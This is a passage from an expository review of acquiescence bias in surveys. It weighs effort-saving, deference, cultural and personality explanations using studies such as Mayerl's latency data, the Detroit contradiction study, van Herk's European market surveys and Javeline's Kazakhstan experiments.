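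The Icelandic students also did not agree more often as the questionnaire went on, which they should have done if fatigue leads to acquiescence. However, 44 short statements may not tire a university student much. The statements also came in a fixed order, so if few people would agree with those near the end, this could have hidden an effect of fatigue. Researchers would have to shuffle the order to separate the effect of fatigue from that of the statements themselves. Krosnick reports that other shortcuts, such as giving everything the same rating, become more common towards the end of questionnaires.

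*Different styles different times* (Henninger and Plieninger, 2020) cites Knowles and Condon's work as evidence that cognitive load increases acquiescence. But it says the wider research on how personality and circumstances affect response styles is inconsistent, and suggests that response times might help.

### Fast and slow answers

In *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys*, the sociologist Mayerl (2013) combined answering times with a split-ballot experiment, using data from a 2005 telephone survey of 2,002 people across Germany. Interviewers pressed a key when they finished reading a question and again when the respondent answered. Some people answer quickly whatever the question, so Mayerl adjusted each time for the person's speed on three simple factual questions, such as their year of birth. He then divided the answers to each statement into a faster and a slower half.

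About 250 respondents heard each original statement and another 250 or so heard its negation. The statements measured how much people enjoy thinking, which is a rather apt subject for a study of mental effort:

| | Fast answers | Slow answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agree: "I like abstract thinking" | 59.8% | 30.2% |
| Disagree: "I do not like abstract thinking" | 31.4% | 46.8% |
| **Gap, in points** | **+28.4** | **−16.6** |
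| Agree: "I like to think for hours about something" | 56.4% | 34.0% |
| Disagree: "I do not like hours of thinking about something" | 42.5% | 48.8% |
| **Gap, in points** | **+13.9** | **−14.8** |

Fast respondents seem to have acquiesced heavily, as we would expect if they were saving effort. If slow respondents did not acquiesce, the gap among them should have been around zero, but it was strongly negative. Mayerl suggests that people who deliberate are more sceptical, and that negative wording brings this out.

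A simpler explanation is that "agree" is a quicker answer than "disagree". Imagine that nobody acquiesces, and that 50 out of every 100 people agree with a statement while 50 agree with its reverse. Because agreeing is quicker, the faster half of the answers to each wording contains 30 agreements and 20 disagreements. In this half, 60% agree with the statement but only 40% reject its reverse, a gap of +20 points. The slower half contains the remaining 20 agreements and 30 disagreements, so its gap is −20. Sorting by speed makes the faster half look acquiescent and the slower half look the opposite, even though every respondent was consistent.

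Mayerl's second statement looks very much like this. Before he divided the answers by speed, 47.6% agreed with it and 46.8% rejected its negation, a gap of only 0.8 points. The first statement had an overall gap of 7.7 points, which differences in speed cannot produce, so some people probably did acquiesce there. But the table doesn't show that they did so because they were in a hurry, since Mayerl measured how fast people answered and did not control it. To show that haste causes agreement, an experimenter would have to hurry some respondents at random, much as Knowles and Condon increased the load on theirs.

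Mayerl's other analysis avoids part of this problem by measuring acquiescence across the whole interview. He counted how often each respondent chose "totally agree" on 100 questions about a wide variety of subjects. He then used this count to predict their attitude towards donating to charity, along with their more specific beliefs about donating. The count was a significant predictor among the 557 people who answered the charity questions quickly, but not among the 557 who answered slowly.

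This fits the effort-saving explanation, but the difference between fast and slow respondents could easily be chance. The coefficients were .061 for fast respondents and .025 for slow ones (omitting the minus signs, which come from the coding), each with a standard error of about .02. The difference is only about 1.2 times its own standard error. A count of "totally agree" answers also picks up people who simply prefer the ends of the scale.

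### People who don't care about the topic

Krosnick reports that acquiescence is no more common among people who consider a topic less important personally, who have weaker feelings about it or who are less confident in their opinions. If people agree to save effort, these respondents should acquiesce more, because someone who finds a topic unimportant has little motivation to think about it and someone who is unsure of her opinion has no ready answer. Krosnick calls this finding the only evidence inconsistent with satisficing, and he doesn't explain it.

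Krosnick and Schuman (1988), one of Krosnick's two sources for the finding, reported the same result for the order of answer options, another effect that he attributes to satisficing. The order effect was no stronger among people with unimportant, weak or uncertain opinions, although other studies found that it was stronger among people with limited cognitive skills. Mayerl's data raise a similar doubt. He assumed that members of charitable organizations would have attitudes towards charity that came to mind more readily, which should protect them from acquiescing when they answered quickly. The coefficient was .053 for members and .064 for non-members, which are practically the same given standard errors of around .03.

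People's ratings of a topic's importance contain some information about who is inclined to think, since, according to Krosnick, people who rate an issue as less important are more likely to choose "no opinion" on it. The measurements could still be at fault, because these ratings also come from survey scales, and a respondent who is saving effort may call everything "very important".

That finding suggests another possible defense of the theory, which is that uninterested people may choose "no opinion" when they can, which would leave fewer of them to acquiesce. This defense applies only to questions that offer the option, and even there the evidence weighs against it, because the Bovitz panel showed larger gaps when respondents could choose "not sure".

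A more promising reply is that respondents bring the same motivation to the whole questionnaire, whatever the topic of each question. A respondent who wants to get off the phone will rush through every question, including those on subjects she cares about. Someone with no interest in local government may still answer carefully because she promised to help. Fatigue and a dislike of thinking, which Krosnick does link to acquiescence, affect how a person answers every question. The theory can still hold if this reply is right, but Krosnick would have to remove topic importance from his list of motives.

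The result for confidence is harder to explain away. A respondent who is sure that she wants more cycle lanes doesn't have to search for reasons on both sides, so fatigue should hardly affect her. If she is as likely to acquiesce as someone who is unsure, weak satisficing cannot be the main cause. Strong satisficing can explain the result, because a firm opinion makes no difference to a person who never consults it. But Krosnick also cites studies in which people listed their thoughts as they answered, and these found the bias towards supporting reasons that weak satisficing requires. A respondent who skips recall altogether would have no such reasons to list.

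## Agreement as deference to the questioner

Interviewers are often strangers with more education than the respondent, and sociologists explain acquiescence by this relationship. In Krosnick's summary of their view, respondents who see the interviewer or researcher as having higher social status defer to them out of courtesy and respect, and so endorse whatever they seem to be asserting.

This explanation has some support from how people behave in conversation. *Response Effects in Surveys* (1974), a review of how survey procedures affect answers, calls the interview "a controlled social interaction between two people". Schaeffer and Presser (2003) add that people bring norms to the interview that they learned in other situations. Someone who has never contradicted her doctor or her children's teacher may also be reluctant to contradict a researcher.

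Respondents also look for the researcher's opinion in the wording, because in ordinary conversation a person who makes a statement usually believes it. Krosnick describes experiments in which people assumed that a question would give background information first and important information last. They wanted to conform to the researcher's beliefs, so they gave more weight to whatever came last. An opinion is easier to find in a plain statement than in the order of information.

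Interviewers can also change answers by making clear what they want. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes experiments by Charles Cannell and his colleagues in which interviewers asked for accurate answers, commented on how well respondents were doing and had them sign a promise to do their best. About 5% refused to sign. In a small study of media use, 38% of people who received this treatment said they had read the editorial page the day before, compared with 55% of those who did not. The treatment probably made people think harder as well as try to please, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of courtesy. It still shows that respondents adapt to a questioner whose wishes are clear. When an interviewer only reads out statements, respondents have to guess what she wants, and agreement is a reasonable guess.

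### Two contradictory statements in Detroit

The sociologists Lenski and Leggett published the classic study of deference in interviews in 1960. They expected low-status respondents to defer to middle-class interviewers, even if this meant contradicting themselves. Interviewers presented two contradictory statements, far apart in the interview, to a cross-section of Detroit residents, and nearly 8% agreed with both.

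If the statements had come one after the other, even a very courteous respondent would have noticed that the interviewer could not believe both. With many other questions in between, she could treat each statement as the interviewer's opinion when she heard it. Krosnick reports that people are more likely to acquiesce to the same degree on questions that come close together, so the separation may also have made double agreement less common.

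The 8% rate of double agreement is well below Krosnick's average of 22%, perhaps because the Detroit statements contradicted each other so sharply. But 8% is an average for the whole sample. If half the sample had low status and all the double agreement came from that half, the rate in that half would be 16%.

Lenski and Leggett had expected deference to produce these contradictions, and they interpreted the result that way. But people who had lost track of the interview or wanted to get it over with could also have agreed with both statements. To show that deference was the cause, a researcher would have to send interviewers of a different class to similar respondents and find fewer contradictions.

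The study's warning about attitude scales is more secure because it applies whatever causes the agreement. Lenski and Leggett said their result raised serious questions about the validity of the A-scale and the interpretation of the F-scale. The A-scale measures anomie, a sense that social rules have broken down and that the future holds little hope, and the F-scale measures authoritarianism. Agreeing with statements counts towards a high score on both scales.

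A similar statement appears in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The item, *anomia6*, says that it is hardly fair to bring a child into the world, given how the future looks. In 1973, 36% of respondents agreed. Now imagine two groups of 100 people, one of low status and one of high status, in which 30 people really hold this bleak view and 70 hold the opposite one. In the low-status group, 16 people, drawn evenly from both camps, agree with anything the interviewer reads out:

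| | Low-status group | High-status group |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the bleak statement | 41% | 30% |
| Agree with a hopeful opposite | 75% | 70% |

Although the groups have the same opinions, a researcher who used only the bleak statement would conclude that people of low status despair more. Using only the hopeful statement would make them seem more optimistic.

Lenski and Leggett's distinction between validity and interpretation also makes sense. Courtesy has nothing to do with despair, so agreeing out of courtesy is an error on the A-scale. But the F-scale is supposed to measure submission to authority, among other things. A respondent who agrees because the interviewer seems important may therefore deserve some of her high score on it, though not for the reason the researcher has in mind.

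Carr's 1971 paper on acquiescence returned to the anomie items, and Krosnick cites it together with the Detroit study for the deference explanation. Deference is hard to detect with these items because poor people may have good reasons to be pessimistic. If they agree more often with bleak statements, the researcher also needs their answers to hopeful versions to tell whether they are agreeing because of hardship or out of deference.

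### Respect, fear and politeness

"Deference" covers at least three reasons for agreeing, which predict different things.

One reason to defer is respect for the questioner's judgement. *Is Deference the Price of Being Reasonable?*, a paper on status in small groups, describes how people working together on a task come to share expectations about whose contributions are worth most, and how those ranked low have to defer to the others' judgement. A respondent who ranks herself below the researcher may likewise conclude that the statement is probably true. Of the four steps of answering, deference has then changed the judgement step, and her answer honestly reports what she concluded.

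If people agree with statements out of respect for the researcher, they should do so most on subjects the researcher might know more about, such as the causes of crime. They should do so much less on statements like "I enjoy socializing", where the respondent knows the answer better than the researcher does. Respect alone therefore doesn't easily explain acquiescence on personality questionnaires.

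A respondent who agrees out of fear keeps her own opinion but hides it because agreement seems safer. Gunnar Myrdal's study of American race relations, *An American Dilemma*, describes how a Black person in the South could gain more protection by becoming personally dependent on a white person and acting out "a role of deference and humility". The role did not require believing what the white person said. Someone who had learned it might well perform it for a white interviewer too. In a health survey, a patient might worry that she would lose treatment if she gave the wrong answer.

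Fear leads a respondent to acquiesce only when she can't tell what the questioner wants to hear, or believes that contradicting any statement is dangerous. Otherwise, she would give whichever answer seemed safe. If an official-looking interviewer read her both statements, she would disagree with "The police treat people here unfairly" and agree with "The police treat people here fairly". Her answers would be consistent, so comparing them would not reveal her fear.

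Respondents can agree out of politeness even if they neither respect nor fear the questioner. Krosnick cites the linguists Brown and Levinson, who observed that agreeing with people is more polite than disagreeing. Agreeing lets the conversation move on without the risk of causing offence or having to explain oneself. A respondent may think a statement is silly and still agree with it, much as she would agree with a neighbour that it has been a terrible summer.

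For strong satisficers, politeness only affects which easy answer they pick. In the deference explanation, it can lead respondents to agree even when they have carefully formed a different opinion. Giving respondents plenty of time and energy should therefore reduce agreement that comes from satisficing, but polite respondents would still have as much reason to agree.

Interviewers can make disagreement less awkward. The General Social Survey introduces its anomie statements by telling respondents that some people agree and others disagree with each one. In 1973, 61% rejected the statement about bringing a child into the world, so most people evidently felt free to contradict what the interviewer read out, although politeness may give people less reason to agree with such a gloomy statement. If politeness is an important cause of acquiescence, an introduction like this should reduce acquiescence,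 and a split-ballot experiment could test whether it does.

These are the main predictions:

| | Questioner has higher status | Questioner is an equal | Respondent is alone but gives her name | Respondent is alone and anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Respect** | More agreement | Little effect | Continues if she respects the institution | Continues if she respects the institution |
| **Fear** | More agreement, if the questioner has power over her | Little effect | Continues | Disappears, if she trusts the anonymity |
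| **Politeness** | Perhaps somewhat more agreement | Continues | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |

Being alone and being anonymous have different effects. A tenant who fills in her landlord's questionnaire at home has nobody in the room to offend, but she still has reason to be careful if her name is on the form. A stranger who asks her opinion in the street has no power over her, yet may still get a polite "yes". A researcher who only compares interviews with paper forms cannot separate the two effects.

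The interviewer's race could matter for similar reasons. Suppose researchers randomly assigned Black and white interviewers to Black respondents in a segregated town. If fear caused the acquiescence, it should be much lower with Black interviewers, whereas acquiescence out of ordinary politeness should persist with both. A difference still wouldn't show whether respect or fear was the cause, because white people in such a town had both higher status and more power. On the telephone, the comparison would also depend on whether respondents could tell the interviewer's race.

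Acquiescence is more common in telephone interviews than in face-to-face ones. Respect and politeness do not easily explain this difference, since a visible interviewer gives more signs of her status and is harder to contradict. Krosnick suggests that people feel more accountable face to face and so take more care. Fear could explain the difference if respondents were suspicious of an unknown caller, but that explanation would not depend on the caller's status.

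### The mixed record on social status

If people agree out of deference, those of lower status should acquiesce more. Krosnick found that some studies showed this but just as many did not. He cites four of each as examples, and the Detroit study is one of those that found a link.

An even split in the findings suggests a weak link, or one that appears only in some circumstances. If there were no link, only about one study in 40 would find a statistically significant result in the predicted direction by chance, at the usual 5% threshold. If the link is weak and the studies are fairly small, about half of them might detect it. Unpublished failures could, however, make the evidence look stronger than it is.

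Deference is hard to tell apart from effort-saving, mostly because people of low status usually have less schooling, so both explanations predict that they will acquiesce more. Researchers can compare people with the same schooling, but education is part of what gives people status, so the comparison removes some of the difference in deference along with the difference in skill.

It is more useful to vary the interviewer. In the following invented example, the figures are gaps in points between two opposite wordings:

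| Respondent | Interviewer | If deference is the cause | If schooling is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low status, little schooling | Middle-class | 15 | 15 |
| Low status, little schooling | Working-class | 5 | 15 |
| High status, much schooling | Middle-class | 5 | 5 |
| High status, much schooling | Working-class | 5 | 5 |

The two explanations differ only in the second row. A survey that uses only middle-class interviewers will find the same pattern under either explanation, however large its sample. The relevant measure is the social distance between interviewer and respondent, which researchers measured directly in a telephone survey of Latino and other American respondents.

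The same ambiguity affects a contrast that Kalton and Schuman drew in 1982 between psychological tests, where most psychologists by then thought acquiescence mattered little, and social surveys, where there was evidence that it mattered more. In one survey experiment, 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, but only 43.2% disagreed with the opposite statement. The wording also changed how the answers related to education. Deference could explain why surveys are more vulnerable, because their interviewers question people from every social class, but so could the large differences in schooling among those people.

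Class may also affect how people talk in an interview. Strauss and Schatzman (1955), in *Social Class and Modes of Communication*, found that lower-class and middle-class respondents differed in the number and kinds of perspective they used, as well as in grammar and vocabulary. SSRC's *Language as Obstacle and as Data in Sociological Research* points out that some people's own culture does not expect them to have opinions or information on certain topics. When an interviewer insists on an answer, such a person may agree simply because she has nothing else to offer. This would look like deference, but it better fits the early idea that people acquiesce when they are at a loss to answer.

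Lechner, Partsch and colleagues (2019) tested both schooling and deference in *Individual, situational, and cultural correlates of acquiescent responding*, using World Values Survey data from 90,347 people in 60 countries. Acquiescence was higher among people with less education and among those who valued deference, defined as conformity and tradition. This suggests that both explanations are partly right. These values measure deference more directly than social status does, but they came from respondents' own survey answers, so a habit of agreeing with statements could also make people appear to value deference more, unless the researchers corrected the scores for it.

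People interviewed in greater privacy acquiesced slightly less, but this link disappeared once Lechner and colleagues accounted for respondents' characteristics. This is weak evidence against the idea that people agree because others might overhear. It is less informative about deference to the interviewer, who hears the answers even when nobody else is in the room.

Lechner and colleagues were surprised to find more acquiescence among people who showed greater interest in the interview. If people acquiesced to save effort, interested respondents should do it less. Courtesy fits the finding better, since someone who is enjoying a conversation has more reason to keep it pleasant. But respondents may also seem interested to an interviewer because they agree with everything.

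### Authority without an interviewer

People also acquiesce on printed and online forms, where they have no interviewer to please. Defenders of the deference explanation can reply that respondents see the form as authoritative, since it may have a university's name at the top and somebody there wrote the statements. Krosnick's summary covers this case because it includes deference to the researcher as well as to the interviewer.

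The reply is most convincing for respect, since a person can respect an institution she has never visited. It also works for fear if the institution can identify her. It is less convincing for politeness, because few people feel a need to be polite to a form. The reply also cannot easily explain why the Dutch students preferred "yes" and "true" on a form without questions, since there was no statement for them to defer to.

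Removing the interviewer would not show whether people agree out of deference, because it changes several things at once. Hope, Campanelli and colleagues, who compared face-to-face, telephone and web surveys, expected an interviewer to encourage accuracy and make the task easier, but also to reduce privacy. A paper form might therefore reduce deference but increase carelessness, and total acquiescence might hardly change.

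If any survey form can carry authority, defenders of the deference explanation have to say which forms carry more. One prediction is that people will agree more with the same statements when they come from a respected university than from an unknown company. Krosnick cites a 1977 study in which people chose "no opinion" less often when the survey's sponsor sounded prestigious. He takes this as a sign that respondents tried harder, but they may also have felt obliged to give an important sponsor a proper answer. To distinguish effort from deference, researchers would have to vary the sponsor's name at random in a split-ballot experiment. Under the prestigious name, the difference in answers between the wordings should be larger if respondents are deferring and smaller if they are trying harder.

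## Agreement as a cultural style or personal disposition

Respondents who agree to save effort or out of deference are reacting to a situation, such as a dull questionnaire or an imposing interviewer. Other researchers suggest that some people agree readily in any situation, because their culture discourages contradiction or because they have an agreeable personality. If so, the same groups and individuals should agree more often than others whatever the topic or answer format, and should still do so years later.

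### Why a culture might encourage agreement

The most common cultural explanation is collectivism. People in a collectivist culture think of themselves mainly as members of a family or another group, and they put its harmony before their own preferences. Someone brought up this way learns to avoid open disagreement, so even ticking "disagree" on a form may feel rude. In an individualist culture, people expect each other to have opinions of their own, and contradicting someone carries less social risk.

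Another proposed cause is power distance, the degree to which people in a society accept an unequal distribution of power. This extends the deference explanation to whole societies. Where power distance is high, employees rarely contradict managers, and respondents may likewise avoid contradicting a researcher.

Some cultures also expect social encounters to be pleasant. The Latin American norm of *simpatía*, for example, calls for warmth and avoiding conflict. Unlike power distance, it applies between equals, so a respondent who follows it should agree with a neighbour as readily as with an official. Smith (2004) described acquiescence as part of a culture's communication style. If so, respondents may say "yes" out of ordinary courtesy, and researchers may mistake this for an opinion.

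People learn all these norms, so they should be able to adopt new ones. *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research* (Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier research in which people who had adapted more to a new culture acquiesced less. However, those people may also have had more schooling.

### Cooking, laundry and shaving in Europe

The best-known European comparison uses market research. In *Response Styles In Rating Scales* (2004), Hester van Herk and her co-authors report more acquiescence in Greece, Italy and Spain than in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Her dissertation, *Equivalence in a Cross-National Context* (2000), gives detailed results for the same six countries from surveys of 1,710 women about cooking, 1,789 women about laundry and 3,023 men about shaving. The men also rated the importance of nine general values, such as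 security.

She measured "yeasaying" as the percentage of statements to which a person gave the most positive answer, minus the percentage to which he or she gave the most negative one. These are some of the averages:

| | Greece | Italy | Spain | France | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to cooking | 37.2 | 23.6 | – | 17.7 | – | – |
| Attitudes to laundry | 35.6 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 4.5 | −8.7 |
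| General values | – | 40.3 | 40.2 | 31.4 | 28.8 | 35.0 |

The Greek women scored highest in both surveys that included them. Van Herk also reports the sum of the percentages for strongest agreement and strongest disagreement, which makes it possible to calculate each one. On the cooking attitudes, Greek women chose the strongest agreement for about 47% of the statements and the strongest disagreement for 9%. The French figures were 28% and 10%, so nearly all the difference between the two groups was in how often they strongly agreed.

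The regional pattern is less consistent than the summary suggests. On the laundry statements, Italian and Spanish women scored about the same as French and German women, while Greek women scored far higher and British women lower. Across all 19 sets of statements in the three surveys, nationality accounted for an average of 7.3% of the variation between respondents, so most of the variation was between people in the same country.

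A more basic problem is that every statement was worded positively, so more agreement in one country may mean only that people there held the view more strongly. One statement was "Doing the laundry for your family gives you a lot of satisfaction". British women chose the strongest level of disagreement for about 27% of the laundry statements, perhaps because they disliked doing laundry. Greek women may have enjoyed it more, or seen it more as part of caring for their families.

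The 2004 article partly answers this objection by showing that the ratings did not match national consumer statistics or what respondents said they did. Suppose women in one country agree much more than women elsewhere that they love baking, but bake no more often and buy no more flour. Their extra agreement may reflect acquiescence, but the mismatch doesn't prove it, because people can love baking and have no time for it.

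### Separating agreement from opinion

A balanced set of statements tests the objection more directly. Take two invented countries where 70% and 60% of people agree that adult children should live near their parents. Researchers then ask about the reverse, that they need not:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the statement | 70% | 60% |
| Agree with the reverse, if A holds the view more widely | 30% | 40% |
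| Agree with the reverse, if A acquiesces more | 50% | 40% |

If A agrees more with both statements, a difference in opinion cannot be the whole explanation.

Balanced sets require people in both countries to see the two statements as opposites. In *Clusters of cultures*, Van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen (2016) studied statements about family life and gender roles across Europe and found that this was not always so. They discuss two possible measures of attitudes to women's employment. One says a job is all right but most women really want a home and children, and the other says a job is the best way for a woman to be independent. A woman who works long hours because she needs the money could sensibly agree with both, though a researcher may regard them as opposites. If many women in one country are in her position, the country will look acquiescent.

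Van Vlimmeren and colleagues grouped countries by how people's answers to different statements correlated. This produced four clusters, within which people seemed to interpret the statements similarly. They then added an acquiescence factor to the statistical model for each cluster, which changed how the countries compared. The model assumes that acquiescence is unrelated to a person's opinions on family life. This is risky if collectivism causes acquiescence, because the same upbringing could produce both traditional family values and a reluctance to disagree.

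Translation causes another problem that balanced sets only partly solve. If a translator makes one statement too mild, agreement rises for that statement alone, and comparing it with its reversal can reveal the mistake. But if the translated word for "agree" is weaker than the English one, people will choose it more often for originals and reversals alike, which looks exactly like acquiescence. In van Herk's surveys, bilinguals translated the questionnaires from English, and coordinators from each country discussed the translations. This process may catch a wrong word more easily than a slight difference in strength.

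The language of a survey can affect acquiescence even when the translation is good. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite two studies that found less acquiescence when people answered in a second language. An international survey that uses only English avoids translation, but may make acquiescence look lower in countries where English is a foreign language.

### Ethnic groups in the same country

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing groups within one country. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that in some American studies, African Americans and Hispanics acquiesced more than white Americans. They also cite Ross and Mirowsky (1984), who found more acquiescence among older people and people of lower socioeconomic status in a cross-cultural survey of mental health. Ethnic groups often differ in income and age as well as culture, so a simple comparison cannot show which of these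 explains a difference in acquiescence.

The political scientist Debra Javeline used experiments to rule out one other explanation, real differences of opinion. *Response Effects in Polite Cultures* (Javeline, 1999) describes six experiments in a 1997 survey of 1,986 adults across Kazakhstan, of whom 47% were ethnic Kazakhs and 34% ethnic Russians. Each experiment compared different forms of a question. The sample as a whole acquiesced, and the Kazakhs did so more than the Russians.

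Kazakhs and Russians may well have had different political views. But because respondents were randomly assigned to question forms, that difference would appear under every form, so it could not explain why changing the form had a larger effect on the Kazakhs.

Having six experiments helps because a single one could easily miss a real ethnic difference or exaggerate a small one. If half of each group received each of two forms, one experiment would compare about 470 Kazakhs with another 470, and about 340 Russians with another 340. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups' effects would be about plus or minus 10 points, which is as large as the average gap between opposite wordings that Krosnick reported.

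The result still doesn't show that norms of politeness caused the difference. The groups may also have differed in schooling or in social distance from the interviewers, and the ethnic difference might not remain after controlling for these. But Javeline's experiments are better evidence of a group difference in acquiescence than van Herk's averages, because the experiments don't depend on the groups having similar opinions.

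### The conflict over power distance

To find out which features of a culture matter, researchers have compared countries' acquiescence with their scores on the cultural dimensions of the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede. Johnson and colleagues did this for 19 countries in 2005, and Anne-Wil Harzing for 26 countries in 2006. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas summarize the first study, and Harzing describes her own in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017). In another analysis, van Dijk, Datema and Welten used data from the International Social Survey Program. "Uncertainty avoidance" in the table means discomfort with ambiguous or unpredictable situations:

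| Feature of the country | Johnson and colleagues | Harzing | van Dijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| More collectivist | More acquiescence | More acquiescence | More acquiescence |
| Higher power distance | Less acquiescence | More acquiescence | – |
| Higher uncertainty avoidance | Less acquiescence | More acquiescence | More acquiescence |

Collectivism has the most consistent support, although Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a study by Grimm and Church that found no consistent effect. The results for power distance contradict each other. If whole societies acquiesced out of deference to authority, we would expect Harzing's result, and the result from Johnson and colleagues would be hard to explain.

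Part of the conflict may come from how researchers measure power distance. Harzing used both Hofstede's scores and those of GLOBE, a later international project that separates how unequal people say their society is from how unequal they think it should be. A country could score high on the first and low on the second if its people resent their powerful elites. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas note that switching between Hofstede's and GLOBE's scores sometimes reversed the direction of Harzing's results.

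The statistical method can also reverse the sign. Countries with high power distance tend to be collectivist, so a researcher may try to separate the two by putting both into one regression. Suppose that acquiescence correlates at −.50 with individualism and +.20 with power distance, and that the two dimensions correlate at −.65 with each other. In the joint regression, the coefficient for power distance is then:

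(.20 − .50 × .65) ÷ (1 − .65²) = −.22

The same data would thus show more acquiescence in countries with high power distance overall, but less among countries with equal individualism. With only 19 or 26 countries, a few unusual ones could also determine the direction of the result.

*Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* reports that cultural differences in acquiescence also depend on the answer format. On ordinary agree/disagree scales, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that favour harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence, as the collectivist explanation predicts. But when respondents instead compared themselves with descriptions of other people, it was strongest in cultures that favour self-reliance and consistency. A general habit of agreeing should be strongest in the same cultures in both formats. The result fits a politeness norm better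 if the norm applies mainly to statements that somebody seems to be asserting, but this does not explain why self-reliant cultures acquiesce most in the other format.

### Wealth, democracy and a small national effect

Fischer and colleagues tried to measure national acquiescence without depending on any one topic. They assembled 18 measures, mostly average scores from published studies on subjects such as anxiety, self-esteem and commitment to an employer. If people in some countries agree with statements regardless of content, those countries should score high on all the measures. The mean correlation between measures was only .096. This is statistically distinguishable from zero, but so small that a country's high score on one questionnaire barely predicts its score on another.

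The true effect may be somewhat larger. Some of the questionnaires, such as Rosenberg's self-esteem scale, contain equal numbers of positive and negative statements, so acquiescence largely cancels out of their averages. Smith (2004) had found more agreement between national measures. For one index that he regarded as a sign of acquiescence, managers in 47 countries rated how much they relied on various sources of guidance. Fischer and colleagues suspect that these ratings partly reflect real differences, because managers gave higher ratings in countries where people were more anxious (a correlation of .44). But acquiescence could also produce that correlation if it raised scores on both questionnaires.

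They then combined the measures into an index for 41 countries, using at least three measures for each. The index was higher in countries with less human development (−.55) and less democracy (−.63 on one measure). They suggest that high ratings may be a form of compliance. However, Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite Meisenberg and Williams, who found no effect of democracy or political freedom on acquiescence.

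The index is unreliable for many countries. With an average correlation of .096 between measures, only about 24% of the variation in an index of three measures would reflect what the measures have in common, compared with 66% for an index of all 18. The index also correlated at −.50 with the quality of the survey data in a separate personality study, which covered missing answers, careless responses and translation. So some of what looks like a compliant culture in poorer and less democratic countries may result from worse surveys.

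Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that, in Meisenberg and Williams's study, country characteristics explained about 63% of the variance in national averages of acquiescence. If nationality accounts for 7% of the variance between individual people, as it did on average in van Herk's surveys, those characteristics would explain less than 5% of the variance between people.

### How consistent individuals are

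A personal habit of agreeing could exist even if national differences were small. National differences could also be large without any such habit, because a norm that everyone in a country follows would raise everyone's agreement equally. Studies of consistency measure differences between individuals, so they would not detect such a norm.

Krosnick reports these average correlations between people's acquiescence on sets of questions about different things, answered on the same occasion:

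| Formats compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Agree/disagree with agree/disagree | .34 |
| True/false with true/false | .37 |
| Yes/no with yes/no | .16 |
| Agree/disagree with true/false | .36 |
| Agree/disagree with yes/no | .24 |
| Yes/no with true/false | .21 |

If two sets of questions are equally good measures of a general tendency to agree, the correlation between them equals the share of the variation that this tendency explains. That share is about a third for agree/disagree questions and a sixth for yes/no questions. The rest comes from the particular questions and from random error. In van Herk's surveys, people's yeasaying on five-point scales correlated with their yeasaying on nine-point scales at an average of .15 in the cooking survey and .18 in the shaving survey.

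Not even that third is all due to lasting character, since people answered both sets on the same occasion. Krosnick believes that acquiescence comes partly from a passing state, like a mood. His evidence is that answers to neighbouring questions are more alike, although these questions often share a topic, so real opinions could also contribute.

Correlations over time give a better idea of how much of the tendency to agree lasts. Krosnick puts them at about .75 over one month, .67 over four months and .35 over four years. If the correlation had kept falling at the same proportional rate as between the first and fourth months, it would have been only about .13 after four years. The higher actual figure suggests that part of the tendency fades and part persists.

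Random error lowers these figures, so in one way they understate how much of the tendency to agree lasts. Krosnick gives the tendency to agree across many topics an average reliability of .65, so about a third of the variation in scores is error. Correcting for this raises the four-year correlation from .35 to .54 (.35 ÷ .65), so roughly half of a person's general tendency to agree seems to last for four years. That tendency explains only a third of the variation on any one set of agree/disagree questions, so the lasting disposition explains about 18% of that variation, and about 9% of the variation on a set of yes/no questions.

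This is a rough estimate, since the averages come from different studies. They are also not fully consistent, because a correlation of .75 over one month is higher than should be possible with a reliability of .65. One possible reason is that some studies gave people the same statements twice. Someone who loves gardening will agree with a statement about its pleasures both times, and her real opinion will make her seem consistently acquiescent.

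Weijters and colleagues later avoided this problem by giving the same people two online questionnaires, a year apart, with no statements in common. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite the results as evidence that acquiescence is stable over a year. They also cite Billiet and Davidov (2008), who followed respondents for four years and found a stable acquiescence factor behind their answers on two related subjects. Such a factor separates the tendency from much of the random error, so it should look more stable than the simple scores in Krosnick's averages. These later studies strengthen the case for a lasting disposition, but they don't show that it has much influence on any single answer.

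### Weak links with personality

According to Krosnick, most psychologists attribute acquiescence to agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. On this view, agreeable people are cooperative in all their dealings with others, because of their upbringing and perhaps their genes, and they treat questionnaires the same way. People who acquiesce in surveys should therefore also go along with other people's views and requests in daily life. Some studies found that they do, but more studies did not.

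Other links are in the expected direction but weak. People who acquiesce tend to be more sociable, cooperative and sensitive to others, and more inclined to think that outside forces control their lives. Poor measurement of acquiescence explains little of this weakness. A measure with a reliability of .65 would still show a true correlation of .30 as about .24.

Even these weak links may be partly artificial, because psychologists usually measure personality with rating scales, on which a person who agrees with everything can score as agreeable and extraverted. Naemi and colleagues asked a close friend of each respondent to complete the personality questionnaire instead, but Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas do not think this solves the problem, because the friend has response habits too.

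Cabooter (2010) avoided this difficulty by developing a measure of personality that does not use rating scales, and found that people who focus on avoiding losses favour the middle of a scale, while those who focus on making gains favour its ends. This is good evidence that personality affects how people use answer scales, but it does not address their tendency to agree.

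## The case that acquiescence is overstated

Some psychologists argued in 1965 that there was very little acquiescence to explain, so weak links with personality would not have surprised them. They disputed the belief that personality questionnaires measure people's answering habits as much as their character. Much of the argument concerned the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire with several hundred true/false statements. On many of its scales, most of the points come from "true" answers, so acquiescence alone could make two such scales correlate.

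*Response Style and Content Measures From Personality Inventories* (1960) describes one way to separate the habit of agreeing from responses to content by scoring the "true" and "false" statements on each scale separately. If people answer according to content, those who score high on the "true" half of an anxiety scale should also score high on its "false" half. If they agree out of habit, they should score high on the "true" half of every scale, whatever its subject.

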